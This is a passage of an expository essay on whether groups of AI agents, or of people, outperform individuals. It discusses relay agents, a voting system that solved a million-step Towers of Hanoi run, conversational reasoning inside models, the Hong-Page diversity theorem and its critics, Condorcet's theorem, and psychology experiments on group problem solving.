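The relay also ended with exactly the right balance more often, by 64 per cent to 49 at a depth of 20 and by 10 per cent to 0 at a depth of 100. The model predicted the winner correctly each time and came within nine percentage points of every success rate. But all three lengths lie beyond the predicted crossover, so nobody has yet tested the prediction that the single agent wins on ledgers of five or eight transactions. Anchan and Sen based their predictions on separate measurements, but they settled the details of their analysis after finishing all the runs, so they did not fix the predictions in advance.

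The budgets also differed. At a depth of 20 the relay wrote twice as many tokens as the single agent, so the fair comparison is with two separate attempts by the single agent. If one attempt succeeds half the time, at least one of two will succeed between 50 and 75 per cent of the time, depending on how correlated their errors are. The relay's 69 per cent therefore doesn't clearly pass the strict test of interaction. At a depth of 50 the relay does pass, because it succeeded 24 per cent of the time and two attempts at 6 per cent each cannot exceed 12 per cent. At a depth of 100 the relay and the single agent wrote almost the same amount, and the single agent never succeeded.

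So a group can pass the strict test even when its members are the same model, with the same abilities, and could all have read the same record. But one agent could get the same benefit by clearing its context every five transactions and reading its own note. Anchan and Sen make this point about tasks with several branches, calling the second agent incidental. The sceptic is right that one mind is enough for the ledger. But that mind does better working as a series of short-lived colleagues who write to one another than it does thinking continuously, and this is hard to describe as merely thinking faster.

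How far this extends depends on the models and on who reads the notes. Anchan and Sen expect the crossover to move to longer tasks as models get better at using long contexts. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a message can contain everything needed to choose the right action in a form its reader can't use. In its experiments, messages helped when the receiving agent lacked useful context, but when the agent already had good information, the effect varied between receivers.

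### A million steps without a mistake

If nothing is lost in handoffs, each agent can do a single step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. At the time, leading models could rarely solve the puzzle with more than five or six disks.

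Meyerson and colleagues used a new call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small model, for every move. Each call received the general strategy for the puzzle, the position of all the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the new position. The system asked for several independent answers and accepted one once it was three votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

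1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

where k is the required lead. With p at 0.999 and k at 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the whole run should fail about one time in a thousand. The system also threw away answers that were very long or badly formatted, because those were more likely to be wrong and to repeat one another's mistakes. The run finished without an error, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

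This easily passes the strict test. An agent that was right 99.9 per cent of the time on each move and could not correct itself would complete the puzzle less than once in 10⁴⁵⁰ attempts, so selecting among complete independent attempts could not match the system. Meyerson and colleagues call the result a "multi-agent advantage", meaning a solution to a problem that a single agent working as one unit cannot solve.

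That is true of an agent that has to write out a million moves in one go, but an agent that checked each move several times and then forgot it would do just as well as the group. The same model made every call, the voters on each move are parallel copies that exchange nothing, and only the position of the disks passes from one step to the next. The result shows how much a system gains by correcting errors before later steps build on them. It gives little evidence about what different minds could teach one another, especially since the prompt already contained the strategy.

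The puzzle also suits a relay unusually well, because the position of twenty disks fits in a few lines and is all the next agent needs to know. Anchan and Sen calculate that for a million-step run to succeed, the rates of voting error and handoff loss must each be around one in a million or lower. If each handoff had even a one in 100,000 chance of spoiling the work, the run would almost certainly fail. Most intellectual work can't be fully described in a few lines. A scientist who takes over a half-finished project gets the data and the drafts, but not her predecessor's sense of which ideas looked promising.

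### Arguments inside a single model

If one mind can benefit from acting as several, a model trained only to get answers right might learn to do so without being told to. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that this has happened. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas build their essay on this study, which two of them co-wrote.

Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to two ordinary models built from the same base models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four kinds of conversational behaviour in their reasoning: asking a question and answering it, shifting to a different viewpoint, setting viewpoints against each other, and reconciling them. Its counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's.

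The reasoning models showed these four behaviours far more often, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for the length of the text. R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than V3's to contain a question followed by an answer, 21 points more likely to contain a shift of viewpoint and 19 points more likely to contain a reconciliation. For QwQ-32B, the differences ranged from 29 to 46 points across the four behaviours. R1 also showed them more on harder problems.

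Kim and colleagues also asked Gemini to count the voices in each piece of reasoning and describe their personalities and expertise. In a chemistry problem it found five, including a sceptical checker and one that recalled similar reactions. To test whether such judgements were reliable, they gave it 1,196 transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, and its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the real number (0.86). But every transcript had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show that Gemini would find only one voice in the notes of a person thinking aloud.

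Counting behaviours can't show that they help, so Kim and colleagues intervened in a smaller model, an 8-billion-parameter version of R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features, and picked out one that becomes active at expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversation. They then tested the model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 makes 32. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy on 1,024 such problems from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

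The intervention also increased all four conversational behaviours, but it increased checking far more. The model compared its result with the target almost six more times per problem, and shifted viewpoint about once more. Checking helps a lot in Countdown, because it is easy to see whether a sum reaches the target. A randomly chosen conversational feature improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than a randomly chosen non-conversational one, so most of the gain came from something particular to the surprise feature. When the model keeps interrupting itself with "Oh!", it may simply be looking again at what it has just written.

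Kim and colleagues estimate that checking and similar habits account for roughly a fifth of the gain, with the rest coming directly from the intervention. That estimate relies on Gemini to count checking and conversation separately, which their definitions make difficult. One of their examples of a conflict of perspectives is the phrase "Wait, that can't be right", which is also what a single person says on noticing a mistake.

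The training experiments are better evidence that conversation itself helps. Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown and rewarded it only for right answers and correct formatting. Over 250 rounds, its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent, and it began to ask itself questions and set approaches against each other. Reconciling them hardly became more common, so the competing approaches seem to have replaced one another more often than they combined.

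They also first trained some models on worked solutions written as dialogues, and others on solutions to the same problems written as monologues, all with correct answers. After 40 rounds of reward training, the Qwen models that started with dialogues were right about 38 per cent of the time, and those that started with monologues about 28 per cent. In a similar experiment with another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the figures after 150 rounds were 40 and 18 per cent. For Qwen, starting with dialogues mainly sped up learning, since a model without this preparation eventually caught up.

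Since the problems and answers were the same, the form of the reasoning must have made the difference. But a dialogue usually contains more doubts, corrections and second attempts than a straightforward solution. To tell whether several perspectives or self-checking helped, someone would have to compare the dialogues with monologues in which a single voice doubts and corrects itself just as often. Until then, self-checking explains the surprise experiment at least as well as a society of voices does, and it may explain the training results too. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether such reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imitating a discussion.

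On either reading, one model produced for itself some of what a colleague would provide, without being asked to. That supports the sceptic, but it also supports the believer's reply, because training the model only for correct answers made its thinking more like an exchange. The voices still draw on the same knowledge, however, because they all come from the same trained network, and a simulated critic that shares the author's blind spot will miss the same mistake.

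## When differences between minds improve a group's answers

The hope behind cognitive diversity is that a colleague who thinks differently will catch a mistake that a simulated critic misses. Copies that vary only at random can cancel out one another's slips, but correcting an error that comes from their shared method takes someone with a different method. Suppose a surveyor estimates the height of buildings by counting floors and allowing three metres for each. She puts a 40-floor tower at about 120 metres, but its floors are unusually tall and it is really 140. A thousand copies of her would give slightly different answers, because some would miscount, but the average would still be about 120. A colleague who measures the tower's shadow would make mistakes too, but her estimate wouldn't depend on the height of the floors.

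Cognitive diversity also differs from demographic diversity. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, call differences in how people represent and solve problems "functional diversity", and differences in traits such as ethnicity and cultural background "identity diversity". They find it plausible that people's backgrounds influence how they think, but their results concern only functional diversity. They also caution that groups with varied identities often have more conflict and more trouble communicating.

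### Averaging numerical guesses

When people guess a number, we can calculate exactly how much their differences help. Let θ be the true value, s₁ to sₙ the guesses, and c their average. Then

(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − c)²

The left side is the squared error of the crowd's average. The right side is the average of the individual squared errors minus the variance of the guesses. Scott Page (2016) shortens this to "Crowd Error = Average Error - Diversity" in *Diversity Bonuses*. The proof consists of writing each person's error as (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ), squaring it and taking the average. The cross terms vanish because the differences from the average add up to zero.

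Suppose three people guess the weight of a crate that weighs 100 kilograms, and their guesses average 102.

| Guess | Squared error | Squared distance from 102 |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | 144 | 196 |
| 106 | 36 | 16 |
| 112 | 144 | 100 |
| Average | 108 | 104 |

The crowd's squared error is 108 − 104 = 4, the square of its two-kilogram error. The crowd's estimate was more accurate than any of the three people's.

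The identity guarantees only that the crowd's squared error is no larger than the average member's, so the best member can still be more accurate than the crowd. If the guesses had been 100, 112 and 118, the crowd's average would have been 110, although one member was exactly right.

A more varied crowd is not necessarily more accurate. If the person who guessed 112 says 142 instead, the variance rises from 104 to 504, but the crowd's squared error also rises, from 4 to 144, because the average individual squared error rises by more than the variance. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that diversity and average error depend on the same guesses, so they can't be changed independently. He criticises Page for telling students that a crowd can be badly wrong only if its diversity is small. He also acknowledges that Page has written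 elsewhere that picking the most varied people makes little sense, because their average error would be higher.

The variance also includes differences due to chance, so the surveyor's miscounting copies count as diverse in this formula.

Averaging also complicates the strict test of interaction, because a group can exceed pass@n without interacting if a rule can blend its answers into a new one. Suppose a guess counts as right if it is within five kilograms of the truth. All three people in the table are wrong, so choosing any one of their answers would fail, but their average is right even though they never spoke to one another. The strict test is informative when the group must give an answer that cannot be averaged, such as a proof or a multiple-choice option.

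### Votes and shared mistakes

The classic result for questions with two possible answers is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters each choose the right answer independently with probability p. If p is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches one. When p is 0.6, the majority is right 65 per cent of the time with three voters and about 98 per cent of the time with 101. With 1,001 voters, it is wrong less than once in a billion votes. If p is below one half, the probability that the majority is right falls towards zero as voters are added, so a large crowd is almost certain to be wrong.

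Independence is a very strong assumption. Score a right vote as 1 and a wrong vote as 0. The average of n independent votes has variance p(1 − p)/n, but if every pair of votes has correlation r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The average is then only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. For 1,000 voters with a correlation of 0.3, this comes to about 3.3, and however many more voters join, the number can never exceed 1/r, which is 3.33. Ten voters with a correlation of 0.1 are worth 5.3 independent ones, so they carry more information than the thousand.

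This effective number measures the precision of the average vote. How often the majority is right also depends on why the votes are correlated. For example, 1,001 voters might each be right 60 per cent of the time, all copying one voter three times in ten and otherwise voting independently. The correlation is then 0.3, and the majority is right about 88 per cent of the time.

Now suppose nobody copies anyone, but half the questions are misleading. Each voter is right 87 per cent of the time on the ordinary questions and 33 per cent of the time on the misleading ones. Individual accuracy is still 60 per cent and the correlation is still about 0.3. But the majority is almost always right on the ordinary questions and almost always wrong on the misleading ones, so it is right about half the time, less often than a single voter.

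The same questions mislead every copy of a single AI model. A voter who is misled by different questions can improve the group's answers even if she is no more accurate overall. Researchers have to measure whether different AI models differ enough to help in this way.

### Two solvers who get stuck in different places

Averages and votes combine finished answers, but people who solve a problem together can also pass on unfinished ones. Romaniega gives an example with four possible solutions, of which d is the best. Each solver uses its own method to look for a better solution and keeps its current one if it finds none.

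| Current solution | Value | Solver 1 moves to | Solver 2 moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | stays at a |
| b | 1/2 | stays at b | c |
| c | 3/4 | d | stays at c |
| d | 1 | stays at d | stays at d |

If both solvers start at a and work separately, solver 1 gets stuck at b and solver 2 never leaves a, so the better of their answers is b. But if solver 1 passes b to solver 2, solver 2 moves to c and gets stuck there. It then passes c back to solver 1, which moves to d.

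We choose one of the four starting points at random. At least one of the separate solvers reaches d from two of them, while the pair working together reaches it from all four. The pair passes the strict test. A bigger budget wouldn't help the separate solvers, because each always does the same thing from the same start.

That advantage depends partly on a rule against restarting from a different point. If solver 1 could restart at random whenever it got stuck, each restart would reach d half the time, and at least one of four restarts would succeed 94 per cent of the time. The example shows that solvers can find a solution through exchange that they would miss working separately. But a single mind that knew both methods could also make all three moves itself, as we would expect from the sceptics' argument about playing every part.

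### Hong and Page's theorem

Hong and Page built a general model of this kind of search. It has a set X of possible solutions, such as all possible designs for a petrol engine, and a function V that gives each solution a value. Each solver has a perspective, its way of encoding solutions, and a heuristic, which determines which other solutions it considers from the current one. A solution is a local optimum for a solver if the solver finds nothing better from there. A group can get stuck only at a solution that is a local optimum for every member.

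In the theorem, X is finite, values run from 0 to 1, and only one solution, x\*, has value 1. Each solver is a function φ that takes a starting point x to the point φ(x) where that solver stops. Hong and Page assume the following:

- A solver never makes a solution worse, and searching again from where it stopped changes nothing. In symbols, V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x) and φ(φ(x)) = φ(x).
- The problem is difficult, so each solver fails to reach x\* from at least one starting point.
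- The solvers are diverse, so for every solution other than x\* there is at least one solver that moves away from it.
- Exactly one solver has the highest average value over all starting points.

They then draw solvers at random from the pool, and the same solver can be drawn repeatedly. The theorem states that, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N larger than N₁, such that a group of N₁ randomly drawn solvers outperforms a group made up of the N₁ individually best solvers from a separate draw of N.

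The proof has two parts. First, as the random group grows, it eventually contains, for each solution except x\*, someone who can improve on it, so the group always ends at x\*. Second, if N is large enough in the separate draw, the best solver comes up so often that the best N₁ are all copies of it. The copies all get stuck in the same places, and by assumption this happens from at least one starting point.

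Hong and Page also ran a simulation, in which the best solvers were similar rather than identical. They arranged 2,000 solutions in a ring and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver was an ordered list of three different numbers from 1 to 12, which gives 1,320 possible solvers. A solver with the numbers 1, 4 and 11 checks the solution one place ahead, then four places ahead, then eleven, moving whenever it finds a higher value and stopping when all three checks fail. The members of each group took turns, each starting where the last had stopped, until none could improve on the result.

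Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best solvers reached an average value of 92.56, and groups of ten random solvers reached 94.53. When the numbers could go up to 20, the random groups' lead grew from about 2 points to 2.6. With twenty members in each group, the lead shrank to about 0.9, because the larger group of best solvers was less uniform. In one typical run, the ten best solvers averaged 87.1 working alone and the ten random solvers averaged 85.6, so working together improved both groups' results by far more than the difference between the groups.

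*Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains such results by noting that the members of a diverse group set off in more directions and are less likely to get stuck in the same place, while the best individual searchers tend to resemble one another.

### Thompson's criticism and the replies

In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem is trivial. She imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die, with number 1 the best. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six. Ten thousand throws will produce number 1 well over fifty times, so the fifty best solvers are all copies of number 1. The theorem's assumptions already guarantee that all six together always succeed, that number 1 alone sometimes fails, and that fifty copies of it do no better than one, so the group from fifty throws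 does better.

She also objected to how Page applied the theorem. In his book *The Difference*, he advised employers to keep the theorem in mind and seek out difference when choosing two hundred people from thousands of applicants. Thompson replied that the theorem would apply only to an employer who could clone the applicants in large numbers. Real applicants also divide up work. She wrote that ten copies of a house-painting algorithm would all paint the same wall, while ten people probably would not.

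The theorem cannot settle the dispute about parallel copies, because Hong and Page assume that extra copies are useless. Romaniega observes that a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao would do no better than one on a famous unsolved problem under their assumptions. Copies of an AI model that vary at random between attempts, or that divide up the work, don't satisfy the assumption.

Thompson also found an error in the theorem. In her counterexample, solutions b and c have equal value, and solution d is better. One solver moves from b to c and another from c to b, so somebody always moves, as the diversity assumption requires. But nobody who starts at b or c ever reaches d, and the whole group does no better than its best member. The theorem holds if no two solutions have the same value.

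In a 2015 letter that Romaniega quotes, Page replied that the counterexample violated his book's condition that, for any solution short of the best, some solvers can find a higher one. Romaniega objects that the book said only that no such solution is a local optimum for everyone. Whether the example breaks that condition depends on the definition of "local optimum". Under Hong and Page's verbal definition, b is a local optimum for every solver because none of them finds anything higher, so Page is right that it does. But the formal assumption in the 2004 paper requires only that someone moves, and under that assumption Thompson is right. Either way, a small correction repairs the theorem.

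Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, called Thompson's mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity and said she didn't appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. He thought a tie-breaking rule would fix the error. As Romaniega replies, such a rule would choose between b and c but still never lead anyone to d. Kuehn did see considerable value in Thompson's discussion of randomness.

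Neither reply answers the charge of triviality, and Romaniega strengthens it with a much shorter proof, which requires only that the best solver sometimes gets stuck and that another solver can then help. He also shows how easily the conclusion reverses by comparing an able group, in which nobody ever makes a solution worse, with a highly diverse group in which one member makes one solution worse. The diverse group can end in deadlock when members keep undoing each other's changes, so the able group does better.

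He goes too far, however, when he claims that no group in his four-solution example can outperform the best solver without including it. The best solver is solver 1, whose average result over the four starts is 0.75. The example also includes a third solver, whose only move is from a to b. Solvers 2 and 3 together get from a to c and average 0.81, although they reach d less often than solver 1 does. So a group can beat the best individual without including that individual, even if the theorem is a laborious way to show it.

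### How the landscape changes the result

The simulation is more informative than the theorem, and Thompson showed that the two are only loosely connected. In the simulation, all the solvers can get stuck at the second-best solution if they can't reach the best one, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. She reproduced the random groups' win but doubted that diversity explained it. Groups she built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the median of 200 random groups, so she concluded that the benefit came from randomness.

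Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, traced the puzzle to the measure. It compares numbers position by position, so it rates the solvers (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different even though they check the same distances. When they built groups that covered as many different distances as possible, those groups clearly beat random ones. This supports Hong and Page's explanation over Thompson's. The random groups did well because their members together had more distances to try.

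Grim and colleagues also confirmed the original result, with nine random solvers beating the nine best on 97.6 per cent of 1,000 landscapes. But in those landscapes each solution's value is unrelated to its neighbours' values, and a solver that excels on one landscape does no better than the rest on another. The "best" solvers were only the ones whose numbers happened to suit a particular landscape, which we would not normally call expertise.

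They therefore made the landscapes smoother by assigning random values to only one in five solutions, on average, and joining these values with straight lines. Solvers that did well on one of these smoother landscapes also tended to do well on others. Once the average spacing between the random values exceeded four places, groups of the best solvers beat random groups, but only slightly. At an average spacing of six, the best solvers' groups scored 0.760 and the random groups 0.756, out of a maximum of 1.

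At a spacing of eight, random groups regained the lead when solvers could look up to 24 places ahead instead of 12. Increasing the group size also favoured random groups, as did having all members search at once from the same point and then move together to the best solution anyone had found. Mixed groups of best and random solvers often did better than groups of either kind alone.

It is hard to say which of these landscapes resembles a real research problem. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports another replication and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models aren't reliable evidence of when it does. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier studies found that diversity matters more than individual ability when groups estimate a quantity, but that ability tends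 to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems.

### What the members have to exchange

The averaging identity and Condorcet's theorem require only that someone pool the members' answers, so the members never have to meet. Talking before they vote may make each member more accurate, but it may also lead them to share the same mistakes, which reduces how much the vote can improve on their individual answers.

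The search from a to d does need interaction, because solver 2 can contribute only after it receives b. Page draws the same distinction in *Making the Difference*, writing that the benefits of diversity in problem solving come "not through portfolio effects but from superadditivity". A portfolio effect comes from having several separate attempts, one of which may succeed. Superadditivity means that methods achieve more in combination than separately.

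The solvers in these models interact very little, however. They pass on only their current solution, so they never explain a method or learn one. Hong and Page acknowledge that they left out communication and learning. They suggest that people who represent a problem very differently may not understand one another's solutions, and that a firm might do best to hire people who represent problems alike but search in different ways. That could reduce handoff loss while keeping some of the diversity.

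Speed could also replace diversity in the simulation. Thompson points out that the best solver for a ring of 2,000 solutions would check every one. No mind can do this when there are too many possible solutions, so it then matters which ones each solver thinks of trying.

Building on other members' work isn't always better than working separately. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) compared people who each continued from the previous person's solution with people who worked independently and submitted their best result. The better arrangement depended on the complexity of the problem and the skill of the solvers.

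Exchanging ideas can also reduce the differences that made the exchange useful. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, simulated solvers who exchanged ideas only with their neighbours. When the solvers differed in ability, the network did best at every stage if neighbours had different abilities. When they differed in knowledge, it did better in the long run if neighbours knew similar things, because this kept knowledge across the network varied for longer.

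## What experiments on human groups show

The solvers in Hong and Page's simulation pass on their solutions but not how they found them. People can also explain an answer, object to it and change their minds. Psychologists have spent decades testing whether this kind of discussion makes a group perform better than the same people working separately.

Four people have more chances to succeed than one person, even if they never speak to each other. Psychologists therefore compare a group with a "nominal group" of the same number of people, who work separately and whose results the experimenter combines afterwards. If the task has a right answer, the nominal group is scored on its best member's performance, which makes it the human counterpart of pass@n. If the task is to produce ideas, it gets credit for every different idea its members had.

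### Problems on which groups beat their best member

In the letters-to-numbers problem, each letter from A to J stands for a different digit, and the solver has to work out the code in as few trials as possible. On each trial the solver proposes a sum such as A + B, and the experimenter gives the result in letters. The solver then guesses the value of one letter and hears whether the guess is right. Some sums reveal far more than others. The ten digits add up to 45, so a solver who proposes the sum of all ten letters learns from that one result which letters stand for 4 and 5.

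In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), Patrick Laughlin and colleagues gave two of these problems to individuals and to groups of two to five people. Groups of three, four and five proposed more complex equations and needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. Pairs did only as well as two people working separately, according to a report in Scientific American.

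*When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) used the same task with 90 students, allowed at most ten trials, and counted a failure as eleven trials. Individuals needed 9.7 trials on average, the best of three individuals needed 8.5, and real groups of three needed 6.7. Pairs needed 8.9, the same as the better of two individuals. Sixty per cent of the individuals asked for a sum whose answer they could already have known, compared with 20 per cent of the groups of three, so the groups seem to have been better at noticing wasted questions.

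The experiment had only ten groups of three, and it measured performance in trials rather than minutes, so a group that argued over each equation may have spent more time thinking. The groups might also have improved simply by choosing the best of three proposals on every trial, as the Towers of Hanoi system voted on every move. That would still count as interaction, because each member's next proposal would build on the one they chose together, but nobody would have needed to explain anything.

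Explanation probably matters more in a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

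Only about 10 per cent of people solve this selection task alone, as Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier note in *Reasoning as a social competence*. When David Moshman and Molly Geil had students discuss it in groups of five or six in 1998, the success rate was between 70 and 80 per cent. If each person has a 10 per cent chance of solving it alone, at least one member will be right in 41 per cent of groups of five and 47 per cent of groups of six. The students therefore did much better than they could have by selecting among independent answers.

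Later experiments found smaller improvements. In one, the success rate rose from 9 per cent for individuals to 50 per cent for groups, and in another from 20 to 63 per cent. The second result is weaker evidence that interaction helped. If each person has a 20 per cent chance of solving the puzzle alone, at least one of four people will solve it 59 per cent of the time. A group of four could therefore come close to 63 per cent if whoever solved the puzzle always convinced the others.

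### Why brainstorming groups fall short

The advertising executive Alex Osborn, who invented brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that the average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. His rules were to produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, build on other people's and never criticise. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments that compared real groups with nominal groups, whose members work alone and have their ideas pooled afterwards. The nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of the experiments. The other four, which all used pairs, found no difference.

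In Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment, groups of four schoolboys had fifteen minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign workers. The real groups averaged 28 different ideas and the nominal groups 74. The real groups averaged between two and three ideas that raters judged good, and the nominal groups between nine and ten.

Diehl and Stroebe considered whether group members were leaving the work to others or were afraid of looking foolish. Both had some effect in their experiments, but neither explained most of the gap. They then tested whether having to take turns caused the gap. Some students sat in separate rooms with lights that showed when another member was talking, and they could speak only when nobody else was.

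| How the four people worked | Different ideas in 15 minutes |
|---|---|
| Together in one room | 56 |
| Apart, taking turns and hearing one another | 38 |
| Apart, taking turns but hearing nothing | 46 |
| Apart, with lights they could ignore | 103 |
| Apart, with no lights | 106 |

Each row averages only three groups, but the gap between people who took turns and those who did not is far too large to be due to chance. Waiting cut the number of ideas by more than half, even when people could not hear one another. The real groups had time to spare, since talk filled only 73 per cent of the session. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people cannot develop their next idea while they are holding on to one until their turn.

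This loss comes almost entirely from coordination, and much of it comes from speech. Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, combined the earlier studies and found that the loss was larger in bigger groups and when people spoke their ideas into a tape recorder instead of writing them down. A group that exchanged written notes would avoid some of the loss. But in the experiment with the lights, people who could hear others' ideas, and might have been inspired by them, produced no more ideas than people who could not.

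### When the right answer wins

Laughlin called problems with a demonstrably correct answer intellective tasks and those without one judgmental tasks. The card puzzle is intellective, since a student who has solved it can show the others why the 7 matters, and they can check the argument themselves. Nobody can show in this way that a suggestion about foreign workers is right, so that task is judgmental, and Osborn's rules also forbid anyone to say that a suggestion is wrong.

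Psychologists describe a group's behaviour on intellective tasks with two simple rules. Under "truth wins", the group gives the right answer whenever at least one member has it, so its success rate is pass@n. Under "truth-supported wins", a correct member needs at least one ally. For n members who are each right with probability p, that happens with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

If each of five members has a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem alone, the group succeeds 83 per cent of the time under the first rule, where one member with the answer is enough, and 47 per cent under the second, where two are needed. The University of Oregon lecture notes *Group Problem Solving* report that groups generally follow the second rule and do worse than their best member, except on puzzles whose answer is obvious once someone has seen it. If each member's chance is 10 per cent, the second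 rule predicts that the group will succeed only 8 per cent of the time. Moshman and Geil's groups did far better than either rule predicts, so some of them must have reached an answer that no member would have given alone.

Rule induction, in which people guess a hidden rule from examples, is an intermediate case because an example can refute a guess but can't prove one. *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, an experiment by Laughlin and colleagues, compared groups of four with four independent individuals. The groups matched the best individual at avoiding hypotheses that the evidence ruled out, where a member could show that a guess was wrong, but matched only the second best at finding the correct hypothesis.

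Mercier and Sperber explain this pattern with their argumentative theory, according to which people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge other people's attempts to persuade them. People making an argument look for support for what they already believe and are easily satisfied, but they are much more demanding when they judge an argument for a view they don't share. Someone reasoning alone therefore tends to become surer of her first guess. In a group that disagrees, someone has a motive to find the flaw in each guess, so good arguments tend to beat bad ones.

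The theory would explain why people find it hard to criticize their own reasoning, and why talking helps more with the card puzzle than with brainstorming. But an experiment on the card puzzle makes this explanation less certain. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation*, Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu replaced discussion with competitive auctions, and people learned as much as they did in ordinary groups. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute this to pooled information and to feedback from winning or losing money. Argument may therefore be only one of several ways a right answer spreads. Group experiments also do not show what reasoning evolved to do, because people could argue well in groups even if reasoning had evolved for solitary planning.

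### Facts that never come up

Groups should do especially well when each member knows something that the others don't. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) tested this with students who read about three candidates for student president and then chose one in groups of four. There were sixteen items of information about each candidate. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. The remaining items were neutral.

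Stasser and Titus gave every member of some groups all the facts. In the other groups, each member got only two of A's eight good points but all four of its bad ones. Together the members had all eight good points, so a group that pooled its knowledge could have discovered that A was best. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, and researchers have since built versions of it for groups of AI agents.

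| What members had read | Members preferring A before discussion | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 67% | 83% |
| Part of the facts, favouring B | 25% | 24% |
| Part of the facts, favouring B for some and C for others | 21% | 12% |

Discussion helped the groups whose members all had the same facts. Of the 38 groups with split facts, only 18 per cent chose A, about as many as would have done so by adopting the first opinion of a member picked at random. Where the facts favoured B, the share of members who preferred B rose from 61 per cent before the discussion to 75 per cent after it. All seven groups that chose A included at least two people who had preferred A from the start.

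Stasser and Titus explain part of this by sampling. If each member mentions any fact she knows with probability q, a fact that all four know comes up with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁴, and a fact that only one knows comes up with probability q. If q is 0.3, these probabilities are 76 and 30 per cent. People also prefer to mention facts that support the candidate they already favour. After the discussion, members of the groups with split facts remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all read beforehand.

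The effect has replicated well. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group decision-making task* cites an analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues, in which groups were eight times less likely to find the best option when the facts were split among members than when every member had all the facts. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time discussing facts that everyone already knew, but only the amount of discussion of the other facts affected the quality of their decisions.

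The experiments in *Beyond group level* suggest that almost half of groups would still choose wrongly if they exchanged every relevant fact, because people judge new information by whether it fits the preference they already have. This favours the sceptic about interaction. Individual students who had read everything chose A two times in three, while groups of four who had read everything between them and could talk freely chose A less than one time in five.

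### Guesses that converge

Researchers who study the averaging of numerical guesses also worried about influence. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked people to estimate quantities over several rounds. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reports that some participants learned nothing about other people's estimates, while the rest received information about them between rounds. The informed participants' guesses moved closer together, but the groups' estimates became no more accurate.

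The averaging identity from Page's work shows how this can happen. Suppose the three people who guessed 88, 106 and 112 kilograms for a 100-kilogram crate learn that their average is 102, and each moves halfway towards it. Their new guesses are 95, 104 and 107. The average individual squared error falls from 108 to 30, but the variance falls from 104 to 26, so the crowd's squared error is still 4. Each person's guess is more accurate, but the group's average is not. The members may also take their closer agreement as a sign that they are right.

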